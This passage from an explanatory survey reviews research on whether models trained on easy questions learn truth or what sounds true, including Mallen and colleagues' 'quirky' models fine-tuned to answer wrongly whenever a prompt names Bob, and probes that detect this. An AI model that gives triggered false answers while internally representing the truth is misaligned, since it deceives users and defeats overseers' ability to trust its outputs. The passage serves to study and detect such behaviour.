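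On the puzzles with a tempting answer, the model scored 13%, far below chance, while the control scored 100%. This is good evidence that the model had learned a rival rule. The 59% score on misconceptions is harder to interpret, because the model could have followed different rules on different questions.

A high control score doesn't always mean that the model had the ability before fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 examples for the control so that training would mostly draw out existing abilities, but they found signs that it could also create new ones. Even a model with 7 billion weights solved 99% of one set of hard logic problems after fine-tuning.

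None of the training sets in the table is an easier version of its test. For example, training on programming and testing on misconceptions changes the subject as well as the rule that earns a high score. So the experiments do not show which rule a model would learn if only the difficulty changed.

Larger models did not reliably prefer the intended rule. Among models with 3 to 30 billion weights, the larger ones did better on tests with a big change of subject, difficulty or format, but average performance did not improve with size on the tests that targeted particular rival rules.

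Clymer and colleagues also ran what amounts to an inoculation experiment, mixing examples like those in the test into the 650 training examples. For most of the pairings they examined, as few as six such examples completely changed the result. In one exception, the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in the test, and the model kept judging by length even when 10% of the training examples contradicted that rule.

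### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

A model can give a false answer while its internal activity still contains information about the true one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether training on easy questions could help recover that information. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the labels for Bob marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

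The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to identify either the correct answer or the answer the model gives, because the two are the same for Alice. On Bob's questions, the first rule identifies the correct answers, while the second identifies Bob's wrong ones.

They sorted most questions by a measure suited to the task, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition, and called the top and bottom quarters hard and easy. In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured each probe by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieved is

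gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores ranged from a floor of 0.53 on average, for a probe trained on Bob's labels, to a ceiling of 0.87, for a probe trained on true labels for Alice. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. The best probes therefore mostly tracked the truth rather than the model's output, even on questions harder than any they had trained on.

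This experiment can separate the two rules because the name changes, not because the questions get harder. The correct answer and the model's answer match on both Alice's easy questions and her hard ones. So when Mallen and colleagues moved only from her easy questions to her hard ones, they were measuring accuracy, which fell only slightly, and not which rule had been learned.

The models were also unusually likely to represent the truth, because their fine-tuning included correct answers to Alice's questions at every level of difficulty. A model trained only on easy questions might have no such information about the hard ones. And the result is about the rule a probe learned from a model's activity, while the model itself kept giving Bob's answers.

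Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Similarly, Ahuja and colleagues found that they could recover either of two rules from one network by pruning it.

Mallen and colleagues also tried adding hard questions without labels. Two methods then recovered less of the gap, although a loose analogy with the copied center-embedded statements in the grammar experiments suggests that such questions might help a probe find the truth. One method, which needs almost no labels, fell from 54% with only Alice's easy questions to 15% with all the questions. The other fell from 54% to 36%. The larger set also included Bob's questions, so the hard questions may not have caused the decline.

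### Obvious claims and surprising truths

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) has the most direct test of whether models learn "is true" or "sounds true". It gave models a prompt with labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the labels fit both rules. The test claims were surprising truths and common misconceptions. For example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, although most people would expect the opposite.

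They tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model, that its developers had saved at many points in pretraining. The models switched from preferring what is true to following what sounds true and then switched back, even after trillions of tokens of training. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

Another of their tests shows that such changes can be sudden. The prompt gives three sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, and one that continues the sequence answers 4. The version with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. It is unlikely to have lost and regained the ability to subtract in that time, so the drop to 0% looks like a change of rule.

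Larger models followed the intended rule more often on several of the tests, but they also switched between the two rules, and the same checkpoint could follow the intended rule on one dataset and the rival on another. Wen and colleagues suggest that the rules compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training data determine which one the model follows. Qin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for unstable runs, but the mechanism is still a conjecture in these much larger models.

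The switching also affected later training. Wen and colleagues trained two saved versions on mathematics, one that had done well across their tests and one that had done badly. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the first scored 36.3% and the second 29.8%. The first also scored higher than the final version from pretraining. These scores measure only accuracy, but they suggest that the result of training on easy problems can depend on when pretraining stopped.

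Test sets can also make existing methods look more reliable than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have often used data in which no feature is more noticeable than truth. They built some datasets with a feature more noticeable than truth, others with unequal numbers of true and false examples, and others with questions to which the model could not give a definite answer. Neither the methods that train on easy questions nor those that use no labels did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

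### Rivals, labels and length

"What a person would believe" covers several rules, since a layperson, an expert and a hurried labeler believe different things. There may also be rival rules that nobody planned to test for. Clymer and colleagues noticed a possible one in their results, which was to choose the more predictable response. On the test examples, their reward model chose the more predictable response 70% of the time and the response that followed the instruction 66% of the time. But a further check gave only weak evidence that the model had learned this rule from its training examples.

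Christiano and colleagues try to find rival rules by having one person propose a training method and another describe a bad reporter that the method would fail to rule out. This can reveal rules that nobody has built a test for yet, but it cannot guarantee a complete list.

The experimenter also needs true labels for the hard test questions, so all these experiments use questions that somebody can answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems that people cannot label reliably at all, such as unsolved scientific questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same objection to AI systems that carry out safety research. Developers could train such a system on tasks that are easier to judge, but without a way to evaluate the real task, they could not check whether the training had transferred. The paper suggests improving evaluation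 first, for instance by splitting a hard task into parts that people can judge.

A detector built without labels for hard questions may be able to flag questions on which a model's answers deserve less trust, though it doesn't supply the right answers. Mallen and colleagues recorded the typical pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged questions whose readings departed from it. Their best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5.

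Hard problems often differ from easy ones in length, source or subject as well as difficulty. Hase and colleagues used question length as one of their measures of difficulty. A model that fails on longer problems may have learned the right rule for each step but lost track of the steps, or it may have relied on a pattern that exists only in short problems.

In their study of recursive language models, Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer to work out arithmetic expressions step by step. Both trained on the same calculations, but one read everything written so far, while the other read only the part it was currently solving. Both were nearly perfect on calculations as long as those in training. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the version that read everything scored 24.5% and the other scored 99.3%. Much of the first version's failure therefore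 came from the surrounding text rather than from harder arithmetic.

An experimenter can reduce this problem by matching easy and hard questions for length and subject. Adding some long easy questions to the test also helps. If a model gets those wrong too, its low score on the hard questions is not good evidence that it learned to give the answer people believe rather than the true one.
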